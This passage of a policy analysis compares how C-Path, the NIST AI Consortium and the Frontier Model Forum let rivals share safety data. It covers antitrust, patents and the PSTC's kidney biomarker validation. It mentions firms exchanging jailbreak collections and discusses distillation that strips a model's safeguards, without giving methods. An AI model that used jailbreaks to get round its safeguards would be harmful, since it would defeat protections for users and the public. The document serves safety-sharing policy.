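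The user must also give C-Path a copy of any paper at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal. C-Path may pass the copy to the data owners, who can comment on its accuracy, look for patentable material and demand the removal of their confidential information. The user can ignore their scientific objections but must make the deletions. An owner therefore can't formally suppress a conclusion it dislikes, though it might try to, because confidential information is defined broadly.

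Each data owner can enforce these promises without having signed the user's contract, because it is a "third-party beneficiary" of that contract. C-Path can end a user's access immediately after a breach and order the user to return or destroy the data. If an owner forbids downloads, as some do, users analyze the data in an online workspace that C-Path controls. The platform records all access.

An owner can also withdraw its data later, so a cautious legal department can treat a first contribution as an experiment. In the kidney repository, either side can typically end the contribution agreement with 60 days' notice, after which C-Path stops using the data and removes them from its storage. If C-Path ends the agreement, it must make reasonable efforts to give the owner 90 days' notice and help move the data elsewhere.

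Rival companies do contribute on these terms. By January 2021, C-Path's rare-disease platform had several clinical trial data sets from drug and biotechnology companies. But the process is slow. The kidney repository began as a pilot in 2019, and C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter March 2025* (2025) still listed completing contribution agreements as a goal, covering somewhat more than 10 clinical data sets from organizations already in talks with the repository. Patient privacy probably explains some of the delay, and AI test data would raise fewer privacy problems unless they contained real users' conversations. But negotiating each data set separately takes lawyers' time in any field.

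### NIST's agreement with each member

Each member of the NIST AI Consortium signs its own cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Under Articles 4.1 and 4.2 of the template NIST issued in 2023, proprietary information stays between the member that provides it and the government. Members that want to share it with each other have to make their own agreements.

C-Path also signs a separate contract with each data owner, but it then passes the data on under terms the owner has chosen. NIST's template has no such step, so the consortium gives companies a place to meet but leaves the hardest part of sharing to them. If the six FMF companies had relied on the consortium, they would have needed 15 two-way contracts among themselves, or one joint contract written without NIST.

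A company might well prefer this rule because it has to trust only the government with its secret, not the other members. But if a developer told NIST in confidence about a weakness that its rivals' models probably shared, NIST would need the developer's permission before it could warn those rivals.

Freedom-of-information law still applies to what members give NIST, so anyone can request those records, and NIST must release them unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the details of a safeguard would probably be exempt. But a company can't be sure how the agency or a court will treat every document it shares. The law doesn't cover records held only by the FMF or C-Path, because both are private organizations.

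Article 4.5 sets a 30-day review before a member and NIST publish joint work, the same length as the review in C-Path's user contract. The review gives a company time to check a draft for secrets.

Article 4.6 excludes the results of testing specific models when those results raise national-security concerns. The exclusion is understandable in a consortium that also includes universities, consultancies and foreign companies, but it removes many of the findings that developers and the government most need to discuss. CAISI has separate agreements with leading developers for that purpose, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists confidential sharing of evaluation results among the agreements' uses.

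The consortium is better suited to sharing methods. Members of its Chemical and Biological Security group, for example, can discuss how to measure whether a model gives dangerous help without revealing how their own models scored. This precompetitive work is useful, but a developer wouldn't learn from it about a weakness that a rival had recently found.

It is unclear whether the 2026 amendment changed Articles 4.1, 4.2, 4.5 or 4.6. NIST has publicly described the new limits on what members may say about the consortium, but not the amendment's effect on these articles. NIST said the amendments reflect the consortium's "refocused direction" (NIST, 2026) and sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active. It gives the current template only to applicants that qualify. A company thinking of joining should ask for the template and compare these articles with the originals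 before it shares any data.

The planned national-security research groups might cover some of what Article 4.6 leaves out. But according to PolicyRisk's account of NIST's notice, NIST will decide what classified or national-security work requires only after the consortium launches, so companies can't yet judge how far those groups would let members see each other's results.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement among developers

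The FMF's agreement is the only one of the three designed for competitors to warn each other about dangerous findings. All its member firms had signed by March 28, 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the association had first tried the easier step of arranging briefings on material that members had published and helping notify researchers at the other firms. This material included OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) from Anthropic.

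The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats concern attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. A member might share signs of an intrusion or information about who is behind it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks. They also include a model's ability to act autonomously.

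Members probably find information about capabilities of concern the hardest to share, because a report on a new model's hacking skills also gives rivals some idea of how well the model writes software, perhaps months before it is released.

The FMF tries to deal with this by limiting recipients of shared information to nine permitted uses, all of which concern safety or security. A recipient can use a rival's finding to test its own models, improve its safeguards, detect misuse or prepare for incidents. It can also generate training examples that correct known safety problems.

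C-Path's users have to describe their analysis in advance, whereas an FMF recipient may apparently choose any of the nine permitted uses. The FMF's approach suits urgent findings because a company can protect its users without waiting for someone to approve a research plan. But its limit on use is harder to enforce. C-Path can see which data a user opened on its platform, while nobody can check whether an engineer who knows what a rival's model can do uses that knowledge when planning her own company's next model.

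In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of results. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation data for biology and cybersecurity "dual-use prompts", requests that might serve a legitimate or a dangerous purpose.

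In May the FMF reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible, because six companies that exchange collections of jailbreaks would probably fix at least some of the weaknesses they found. But the FMF has an interest in describing its project as a success, and it didn't give an example that an outsider could check.

Because the agreement is unpublished, it is unclear how many findings members have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates between March 2025 and May 2026, but none gives a number. It is also unclear whether all six firms contributed or a few did most of the sharing.

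It is also unclear how quickly the firms share their findings. A report of a jailbreak is far more useful to the other firms on the day of its discovery than after the firm that found it has spent two months fixing its own models. The agreement may set a deadline or leave the timing to each firm.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) probably have no duty to share. The FMF describes the exchange between firms as "voluntary", which suggests that a member can withhold any finding. If so, companies are least likely to share the findings that would embarrass them most. Reciprocity may help, since a firm that never contributed would eventually annoy the other five, but they are unlikely to notice if a firm withholds a particular finding.

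The FMF has good reason to keep the findings secret, but less obvious reason to keep the rules for sharing them secret. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing, for example, that members had ten days to report a vulnerability or had reported 40 in a year. C-Path publishes the template for its rare-disease user agreement, so a company can read the rules before deciding whether to take part. If the FMF published its equivalent rules, outsiders could judge whether its agreement requires much of members.

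In February the FMF planned to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants to distribute safety tools and other resources that are too sensitive to publish. A pilot would let a developer outside the FMF receive warnings without paying for membership or meeting the safety-record requirement. Members would have to accept a greater risk of leaks, and their lawyers would need to check that the wider exchange stayed within antitrust limits.

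Sharing with governments is less advanced. In May 2026 the FMF was still exploring what would be appropriate. It said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" in slides presented at a NIST workshop two days after its May paper, which has the same title. The FMF argues for keeping sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting because companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem automatically obliges them to report it to a regulator.

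That argument seems right but incomplete. A company shouldn't face a legal duty merely because it warned somebody, but a serious incident also shouldn't be exempt from reporting because the company discussed it at the FMF. A law could avoid both problems by basing the duty on what happened and how much harm it caused, regardless of whom the company told.

### One finding under three contracts

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer discovers a new class of attack on its safeguards. It has 20,000 test results showing how often the attack succeeds against two models on sale and a third that it plans to release in six months. The developer belongs to both the FMF and the NIST AI Consortium. Suppose also that C-Path has opened an AI program and uses the same contracts for it as for drug data.

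Under the FMF's agreement, the attack clearly counts as a vulnerability. If the rules on timing permit it, the developer could tell the other five members that day, and they could start testing their own models. They would have to keep the finding confidential and use it only for safety and security. The developer might describe the attack but withhold the 20,000 results, especially those for the unreleased model, and the agreement's known terms don't appear to prevent this. Nobody outside the six companies and the FMF would learn anything about the attack unless the developer or a future pilot included them.

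If the developer went to the NIST consortium instead, it could give NIST the data as proprietary information under the 2023 template. NIST's experts could study the attack, but the other members would learn nothing about it unless the developer signed separate agreements with them. A joint paper with NIST on how to test for such attacks would go through the 30-day review before publication. If the results showed that a particular model gave real help with biological weapons, Article 4.6 would probably exclude them, and the developer would be better off using its separate agreement with CAISI, if it has one.

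C-Path would begin by negotiating a contribution agreement. The developer could let every approved researcher see the results for the two models on sale, restrict the results for the third to C-Path's own staff, and delay all access until it had fixed the flaw. If the negotiations took two months and the fix was ready by then, a rival that applied immediately could have the data about two and a half months after the discovery. That is too late for a warning, but the rival would have thousands of results to analyze, and the developer could enforce the limits on their use.

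| | C-Path's contracts, if applied to AI | NIST's 2023 template | FMF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the attack | C-Path, then the users the developer allows | NIST; other members only through separate agreements | The other five members, if the developer chooses to tell them |
| When | After negotiations, any delay the developer sets, and review of the request | When the developer tells NIST | Possibly the same day; any deadline is unpublished |
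| Main protection | Limits on access and use that the developer can enforce | Confidentiality between the developer and the government, subject to freedom-of-information law | Confidentiality and nine permitted uses |
| Main weakness | Slow | Rivals may never hear of it | Outsiders can't check what members share |

C-Path would also have to change its contracts so that it could hide entries about new kinds of attack from most platform users. Users can currently read a description of every data set, including those whose contents they can't open, and even a short description of a new attack might show a skilled attacker where to look.

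Removing the developer's name would also be less effective. Many drug companies run similar studies on rats, but few companies build the most capable models, and a model's writing style often identifies it. A rival that read the transcripts could probably guess whose model produced them. C-Path could avoid this by releasing only success rates for each type of test, though researchers would then have less data to work with.

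The developer could use both channels, warning the other FMF members on the first day and later giving its test data to a C-Path-style repository, where academics could use them to build better evaluations. The terms of the FMF's agreement are unpublished, so it is also unclear whether they would let the other five firms add their own results on the same attack.

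## Staying within antitrust law and settling who owns the results

When six competing AI developers warn each other about dangerous flaws, they exchange confidential information, which carries legal risk in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can help competitors reach such an agreement, or stop competing without one. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they judge most information exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. According to the US government's note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010), an exchange is more suspect if it covers prices or new products, if the information is recent, if the industry has few firms, or if those firms deal with each other directly and often.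 It is less suspect if the information is old or public, or if an intermediary handles it and limits who can see it. In 1925, the Supreme Court let flooring makers share figures on past sales, partly because they also made the figures public. In 1969, it ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told each other their latest prices, although it found no agreement to stick to a price.

A company that loses an antitrust suit normally owes three times the damage it caused. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* reduces this risk for companies that do research together. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit may have to pay the venture's legal costs. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, these protections are automatic, but to limit the damages it could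 owe, a venture must give its members' names and its aims to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The department then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. After that, the venture can still be sued, but if it loses a suit over a $10 million loss, it owes $10 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $30 million.

Calling a project "precompetitive" gives it no legal protection. Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), in *Pre-Competition*, found no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance or court decision that recognizes or tries to define the term. Rivals can harm competition long before they have anything to sell. Suppose several drug companies pool toxicity data on a class of compounds and then agree not to develop any of those compounds. Even if they never discuss prices, patients lose the chance that one company would have continued and found a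 safe version.

Contreras and Vertinsky also worry about the opposite mistake, in which companies avoid useful cooperation because it comes too late in development to seem precompetitive. In AI, that could rule out some of the most valuable safety work, such as having a rival test a model shortly before release.

### Whether C-Path and the Frontier Model Forum have filed

Neither C-Path nor the FMF seems to have notified the agencies. Web searches turn up no notice from either organization or from any of C-Path's consortia, but confirming this would require searching the Federal Register itself.

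Research groups in both the life sciences and AI have filed under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1996) covers a drug-industry consortium for toxicology tests on HFA-227, a propellant for inhalers. In early 2026 the Federal Register published a notice with the same title for MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks. The Pistoia Alliance, whose members collaborate on life sciences research, reported changes to its membership in February 2025, according to PRIA's *Pistoia Alliance Updates Roster with New Joins and Farewells*.

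C-Path may have decided that the extra protection wasn't worth the paperwork. A venture that has filed must report every change in its membership within 90 days, and C-Path runs 26 consortia and programs. Also, few people have a reason to sue over a shared test for kidney damage.

The FMF has more to gain from filing. Its members are rich and have a huge number of customers, so a successful claim against them could lead to very large damages. There would also be little paperwork, because the FMF has only six members and their names are already public.

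But the FMF has probably missed its best opportunity to file, because the Act gives a venture 90 days after its members sign a written agreement to form it. All six firms had signed the information-sharing agreement by March 28, 2025, so the filing period for that agreement ended by late June. If the FMF extends sharing to non-members under a new agreement, it might be able to file for that one.

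Even then, the Act would cover only part of what AI developers might want to do together. Its definition of a joint venture excludes dividing up markets, most agreements that restrict what members sell, and exchanging information on prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. The developers could file for a joint study of jailbreaks, but an agreement to hold back a dangerous model would fall outside the Act.

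### Safeguards at each body

C-Path guards against antitrust violations mainly by choosing subjects its members can work on without discussing prices or sales. The PSTC's members, for example, agreed to test each other's laboratory methods to find out which best detect damage to the kidneys, liver and muscles, as Pharmaceutical Executive reported. Sharing data on particular compounds is riskier, because the data can reveal a rival's future products. C-Path reduces this risk by holding the data itself, under contracts that let the owner delay access or hide its name. PSTC members also work under a common legal agreement, which leaves less room for private deals between two of them.

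Antitrust enforcers used to favor arrangements like this. Under guidance from 1996, they normally would not challenge a survey of health-care prices if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and the results combined figures from at least five providers. The agencies have since withdrawn that guidance, but a court reviewing an information exchange would still consider most of the same factors, and C-Path would do fairly well on them.

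The FDA's involvement probably helps C-Path less, because the FDA doesn't enforce antitrust law and its approval of a project doesn't stop the Justice Department or a private plaintiff from suing. Contreras and Vertinsky describe federal agencies encouraging drug companies to collaborate, and the companies coming to act as if this protected them from antitrust liability.

Government officials supervise the work at the NIST AI Consortium, which makes a secret deal on prices less likely. But the contract template NIST issued in 2023 has no antitrust clause. Most of the protection comes from NIST's duty to keep each member's proprietary information confidential, so developers can't learn each other's plans from NIST.

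Members that want to exchange secrets must make separate agreements, which leaves an antitrust gap because NIST doesn't supervise those talks. NIST could easily add a short clause telling members not to discuss prices, customers or release dates. The 2026 amendment may contain one, although NIST doesn't mention antitrust in its FAQ on the amended agreement.

The FMF needs safeguards more than either of the others, because nearly every factor on the government's list counts against it. Its industry has few firms, and they exchange recent, private information that often concerns a particular company's model. The FMF can't solve this problem by waiting three months or combining everyone's data, because a warning has to be recent and specific to be useful.

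The FMF relies on its narrow focus on weapons and cyber risks to stay within antitrust law. It also described this focus to the White House in its *FMF Response AI Action Plan RFI* (2025). A report of a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen contains nothing about prices, and the agreement limits how recipients may use the report. The firms' lawyers helped design these rules. The FMF's *Progress Update* says the resulting system has ensured "antitrust compliance". That may well be right, but it is the FMF's own assessment, and a court could disagree.

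### Sharing signs of distillation

In 2026 the FMF's members began exchanging information about adversarial distillation, and that exchange is harder to defend on grounds of scope alone. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It has many legitimate uses, but developers call it adversarial when someone does it on a large scale and in violation of the original model's terms of service.

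Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes this in comments asking the antitrust agencies to protect more collaboration of this kind. The companies were reportedly unsure what they could legally share and indicated that they would cooperate more if the rules were clearer.

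Developers have a reason to share, because a company that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another, which may not recognize the pattern unless someone describes it. Describing the pattern is probably fairly safe. The risk grows if developers exchange customers' names or agree to refuse service to the same company, because competitors who jointly cut off a customer may be carrying out an illegal boycott. The 1993 Act probably wouldn't cover such an agreement, because the agreement would restrict whom the members sell to. Developers can reduce the risk by each deciding independently whether to close an account.

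Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, made the safety case to a House subcommittee on June 4. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, he argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, criminals can use those abilities without safeguards to stop them. Foreign rivals can also develop their own models faster, and hackers linked to their governments can use the models against the United States.

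The point about safeguards is sound. A developer might spend months teaching its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and a copy might then give that help freely. But Meserole went too far in saying that any effort to secure critical infrastructure will be "ineffective" without a parallel effort on distillation. A water utility that fixes its software is harder to attack, however the attacker's model was trained.

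The developers also have a commercial motive. Someone who distills a model can compete with its developer without paying for all the research behind it, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would want to prevent distillation even if every copy were harmless. The exchange therefore serves both safety and commercial interests, and the balance depends on whom it targets. A start-up that distills a model to write better advertisements may take business from the developer, but it poses none of the large-scale dangers that the FMF exists to address. The safety argument is much stronger against a company that extracts hacking skills and releases them in an open model.

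A safety motive wouldn't settle the legal question anyway. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition. The developers' commercial motive might be easier to defend in court. They could argue that companies will invest more in new models if rivals can't copy them cheaply, and that this investment would benefit competition.

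In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export-control law, but not for an antitrust exemption. He said guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". He also wanted to know when information that companies voluntarily give to the government might become public.

The FMF could also put the question directly to the antitrust agencies, which sometimes review a planned collaboration and send its organizers a letter with their view. The government's note to the OECD cites a favorable 2010 FTC letter to Rx-360, a consortium for drug supply chain safety. Meserole's request suggests that the FMF has no such letter on distillation.

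### The missing guidelines on collaboration

The developers have reason to be unsure. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000, and offered no replacement. They later opened a joint public inquiry into what new guidelines should contain. By the time ICLE submitted comments to that inquiry in 2026, both agencies had acknowledged that they needed new guidelines.

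Simply restoring the old guidelines might not help the FMF much. They included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of any affected market. ICLE wants to bring it back and add a 25% limit for joint research, as in the European Union. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alone surely have far more than 25% of the market for the most capable models.

A separate safety zone in the old guidelines might have suited the FMF better. It covered research collaborations if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration had the necessary resources and incentives. SpaceXAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the FMF, so the FMF might have qualified if the agencies had accepted three of them as close enough competitors. ICLE's proposal to protect sharing information about cybersecurity threats would help more directly, at least with attacks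 on models.

It is harder to tell how much collaboration the uncertainty has prevented. ICLE cites a March 2026 Lawfare analysis that discussed a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies tested only publicly released models, and the analysis suggested that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones. This is possible, but the companies also have strong commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors, and clearer law would not remove those reasons.

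Even clear guidelines wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, because they only describe when the agencies are likely to act. A customer who sued over a joint slowdown would have to show that the developers had agreed to it. Several executives can publicly call for a slowdown without any agreement, but a formal deal to limit the capabilities of new models would make an agreement much easier to prove.

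An exemption from antitrust law would protect developers from such suits, but one broad enough to cover every useful safety discussion might also protect an agreement to keep a cheaper rival out of the market. Antitrust agencies could instead issue guidance that approves the exchange of attack patterns but leaves joint bans on customers open to challenge.

### Patents and the public domain

Joint research may also produce something worth owning, such as a new test or the software that runs it. If members haven't agreed on ownership in advance, each has reason to keep its best ideas out of the project. NIST and the PSTC handled this very differently.

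NIST's 2023 template dedicates inventions from the consortium's work to the public domain, so anyone can use them for free and no member can patent them. NIST didn't devise this rule for AI. A contract it uses at its cybersecurity center has the same rule and adds that the parties do not intend to create any intellectual property. The 2026 amendment may have changed the rule for the AI consortium.

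The PSTC lets companies keep more. Its members may patent the safety tests they develop through the collaboration but must give the other members access, according to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). Pharmaceutical Executive described this access as an opportunity to license the technology, which suggests members might have to pay for it.

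This gives drug companies a reason to join. An inventor can still earn money from its patent, and a member that invents nothing can get access to tests it might otherwise be unable to use. Companies need this access because the patents on safety biomarkers belong to many different firms, as *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a later review of the project, explains. By then the consortium had grown to 16 drug companies. The patent rule may have contributed to that growth, though the prospect of sharing costs and satisfying the FDA probably mattered at least as much.

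NIST's rule gives companies less reason to join, because outsiders get the inventions too. A member gains some influence over the work and learns about it earlier, which may be enough to justify a $1,000 fee. But a company close to a valuable invention would do better to finish it alone and patent it before bringing it to the consortium. NIST's rule benefits the public because no company can charge for a method that later becomes part of a standard.

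The PSTC's rule could cause that problem. When the FDA qualifies a test, any drug developer may rely on it, but qualification doesn't include a patent license. A company outside the PSTC might have to pay a competitor to use the test that its regulator prefers. If the members refused to license it, the excluded company might have an antitrust claim.

Patents probably matter less in AI, where much of an evaluation's value lies in test questions that the model hasn't seen. Once the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them and get a high score that means little. Inventors have to publish a method to patent it, and putting a test in the public domain doesn't help outsiders if its owners must keep the questions secret. An AI body therefore needs rules on who may hold the questions, who may run them, and what happens to them when a member leaves.

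The FMF hasn't published its agreement, so it is unclear whether it has such rules. The answer affects the evaluation data that the FMF has already built from members' shared findings. If each company still owns what it contributed, any one of the six may be able to stop the FMF from giving the data to outsiders.

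## Testing one another's methods and publishing shared ones

When the PSTC's members agreed in 2006 to try out each other's safety tests, they started with the kidneys, where the existing tests were poor. Toxicologists mostly watched two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea (reported as blood urea nitrogen, or BUN). Healthy kidneys remove both, so the levels rise when the kidneys stop working properly. But the rise comes late, and by the time blood creatinine has doubled, the kidneys have lost about half their filtering capacity. Woosley (2010), in *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, noted that the two tests were 105 years old.

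Drug companies knew of proteins in urine that seemed to change earlier, while the kidneys still worked.

### Seven urine markers at three laboratories

The PSTC's kidney group considered 22 candidate biomarkers, according to *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), an assessment of the work for the FDA. *Record of the Consultation on Pharmacogenomics/Biomarkers* (2010), from Japan's drug regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), lists 23 by name. The group had too little data to make a case for most of them and went ahead with seven: kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), clusterin, albumin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin and trefoil factor-3. KIM-1 is probably the easiest to understand, because injured kidney cells make it and shed part of it into the urine, while healthy adult kidneys produce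 very little.

In these experiments, laboratories gave some rats a compound known to damage the kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin or the antibiotic gentamicin, usually at several doses and for 3 to 22 days. Other rats received no drug, or a compound that does not damage the kidneys. Staff collected each rat's urine overnight, measured the markers and corrected for how dilute the urine was. They then killed the rat, and a pathologist examined a slice of its kidney under a microscope and graded the damage from 0 (none) to 5 (massive). The group took this grade as the true measure of damage and assessed how well each marker predicted it.

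Members had dosed rats with more than 40 compounds in all. Merck, Novartis and the FDA's laboratory supplied the rat data that the PSTC sent to regulators, and pooled them in a shared database. The data covered about 1,600 rats, based on counts in the FDA review and the European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009).

The group compared the markers using a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC). For a marker that rises with damage, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one, so a useless marker scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In Novartis's rats, KIM-1 scored 0.89 and clusterin 0.85 at detecting damage to the tubules, the tiny tubes that process the fluid the kidney has filtered. Blood creatinine scored 0.72 and BUN 0.75. The gap was wider for damage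 to the glomeruli, which do the filtering. Cystatin C scored 0.90 and creatinine 0.55, barely better than chance, though only 41 rats had that kind of damage.

The results for KIM-1 at the three laboratories are the best evidence in the package:

| | Novartis | Merck | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-damaging compounds studied | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Compounds that spare the kidneys | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Rats in the KIM-1 analysis (uninjured / injured) | 283 / 132 | 46 / 77 | 28 / 129 |
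| KIM-1 level that counted as a warning, relative to control rats | 1.87 times | 1.88 times | 1.77 times |
| Injured rats that KIM-1 detected | 79% | 99% | 68% |
| Injured rats that blood creatinine detected | 40% | 48% | 34% |

Each laboratory set the warning level so that no more than about 5% of uninjured rats would exceed it. The levels were nearly the same, although Novartis used a different strain of rat than the other two and kept its urine samples on wet ice, while Merck froze its samples on dry ice. The detection rates vary more, probably because the laboratories used different compounds and doses. At all three laboratories, KIM-1 still detected about twice as many injured rats as creatinine did.

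The laboratories weren't completely independent, however. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston measured KIM-1 for Merck, and Joseph Bonventre, a researcher there, supplied the antibodies for Novartis's test. An antibody that also reacted to some other protein could have skewed both companies' results in the same way. Nobody ran the same urine samples through both companies' tests either, which would have been the most direct way to check whether the tests agreed.

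KIM-1 was also the only new marker that more than one laboratory measured. Merck alone supplied the package's rat data on albumin and trefoil factor-3, and Novartis alone supplied the data on the other four. So rival companies repeated each other's tests, as planned in 2006, for only one of the seven markers.

The rest of the consortium took part in other ways. *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare and Goodsaid, 2010), which describes the project, has co-authors from at least 11 drug companies besides Merck and Novartis. Those companies had agreed on a common vocabulary for kidney damage, without which pathologists might have graded the same damage differently, as "slight" or "moderate". They could also criticize the analysis before regulators saw it.

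### A second opinion on the slides

The FDA's reviewers worried most that the pathologists had known which rats received which dose. Pathologists normally know this in drug safety studies because it helps them notice subtle harm. But a pathologist who expects damage may find it more readily, particularly when it is slight, which can make a marker look more accurate than it is.

Blank and her colleagues proposed that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. The PSTC instead sent 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies to a pathologist at SRI International, one of C-Path's founding partners. The pathologist had no marker of his own to defend, but an institute with no ties to C-Path would have been more convincing.

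In the second reading, the SRI pathologist used a scale of 0 to 4 and ignored the vocabulary the companies had agreed on. The FDA team had asked for the slides in random order, but the Novartis slides weren't shuffled and the Merck slides were only partly shuffled, so he could have guessed which rats had received high doses.

Even so, it changed the results substantially. For 42% of the Novartis rats, SRI and Novartis disagreed about whether the kidney was injured at all. With SRI's grades, KIM-1's AUC in those rats fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. KIM-1 was still clearly better, but its lead shrank by about a third. KIM-1 also stayed ahead in the Merck rats, but SRI's grades didn't support the claim that albumin outperformed the old blood tests when the analysis included every rat.

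The two sides also disagreed about rats that had received a toxic compound and had a raised marker but no visible damage. The PSTC wanted to leave these rats out, arguing that the marker might be detecting an injury too early to see under the microscope, or that the single slice might have missed damage elsewhere in the kidneys. The FDA team counted them as false alarms because nobody had shown that such rats usually developed damage later.

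The choice mattered for albumin. PMDA recorded raised albumin in 240 of Merck's 700 rat samples, and 67 of those 240 came from rats without the relevant kidney damage. The PSTC could be right about some of those 67. But a company allowed to discard unfavorable results can make almost any test look good, so the FDA team's rule seems the better default.

These arguments also improved the package. For example, the reviewers asked whether the new markers were better only at finding severe damage, which would make them of little use as an early warning. Merck and Novartis repeated their analyses without the worst-affected rats, and the new markers generally kept or increased their advantage. The PSTC made eight supplementary submissions between August and November 2007, many in answer to requests like this.

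### From rats to healthy volunteers

The PSTC submitted the package to the American and European regulators on June 15, 2007. By April 2008, according to Woosley, both had accepted the seven markers for use in rat studies alongside the old tests. The project took a little over two years from the founding of the consortium.

The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and government agencies, also collected its own data on kidney markers. Takei (2015), in *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, reports that regulators in Europe and the United States accepted HESI's markers in 2010. The FDA's *BQRT Review of HESI Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers* (2010) covers two of them, clusterin and a protein called RPA-1. Clusterin therefore had a second source of data. RPA-1 had been on the PSTC's long list but not among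 its final seven, so HESI covered a marker that the larger consortium had left out.

Moving from rats to people took much longer. The PSTC worked on this with the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a separate partnership. In July 2015 they jointly submitted a panel of six urine markers: KIM-1, clusterin, cystatin C, osteopontin, NAG, and NGAL. Only the first three had been among the seven rat markers.

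To combine the six readings into one number for each volunteer, researchers divide each marker's level after the drug by its level before, multiply the six ratios together, and take the sixth root. The result is 1.5 if all six markers rise by half, but only about 1.12 if one marker doubles and the other five don't change. The combined number could therefore hide a large jump in a single marker, and *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* (Blank and Thompson, 2016) recommended that researchers also watch the markers individually.

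The human data were much more limited than the rat data. The PSTC had enrolled 89 healthy volunteers at one site and could use samples from 76 of them to measure how much the number varies in healthy people. It also had samples from 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer, in a trial with a different purpose. Thirteen had kidney injury after receiving cisplatin, 22 had received cisplatin without obvious injury, and four had surgery alone.

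The panel didn't clearly separate the three groups of patients. As a group, the patients were already outside the healthy range before treatment. Blank and Thompson also pointed out that nobody had checked the warning levels against a second set of volunteers. The FDA accepted the panel in 2018, but only for groups of healthy volunteers in early trials, and only alongside the standard tests.

C-Path's kidney project, its best known, took two years to produce tests for rats and 12 to produce a limited test for people. Members have shared data from more than 90 nonclinical studies and more than ten clinical ones to support this project and later work on other organs, according to the Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*. The kidney project is still a good model for AI, mainly because outsiders can see its numbers, including those that fell when someone checked them.

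### What the NIST groups have produced

Neither AI body has published anything like the KIM-1 results, in which several organizations apply one test and report how closely they agree.

The original NIST consortium had five working groups, one for each of its first tasks, and held a plenary meeting in December 2024. That year NIST published guidance on some of the same subjects, including the risks of generative AI and synthetic content, but it issued the guidance under its own name, so it is hard to tell what the groups added. Members sometimes used the public comment process that was open to everyone. In September 2024 the FMF, a founding member of the consortium, sent NIST a public comment on its draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. The FMF includes the comment in its list of publications.

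The six task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 have not yet published results. The testing and evaluation group has had a head start because NIST already had an outline of its draft standard by September 2025. Such a standard could specify what developers should record when they test a model, including the number of attempts allowed and the tools available to it. It would be roughly equivalent to the PSTC's common vocabulary for kidney damage, which companies needed before they could compare results.

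None of NIST's descriptions of the six groups mentions members repeating each other's tests. The group on evaluation methods comes closest. It will list gaps in the science, but someone will still need to run the experiments to fill them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

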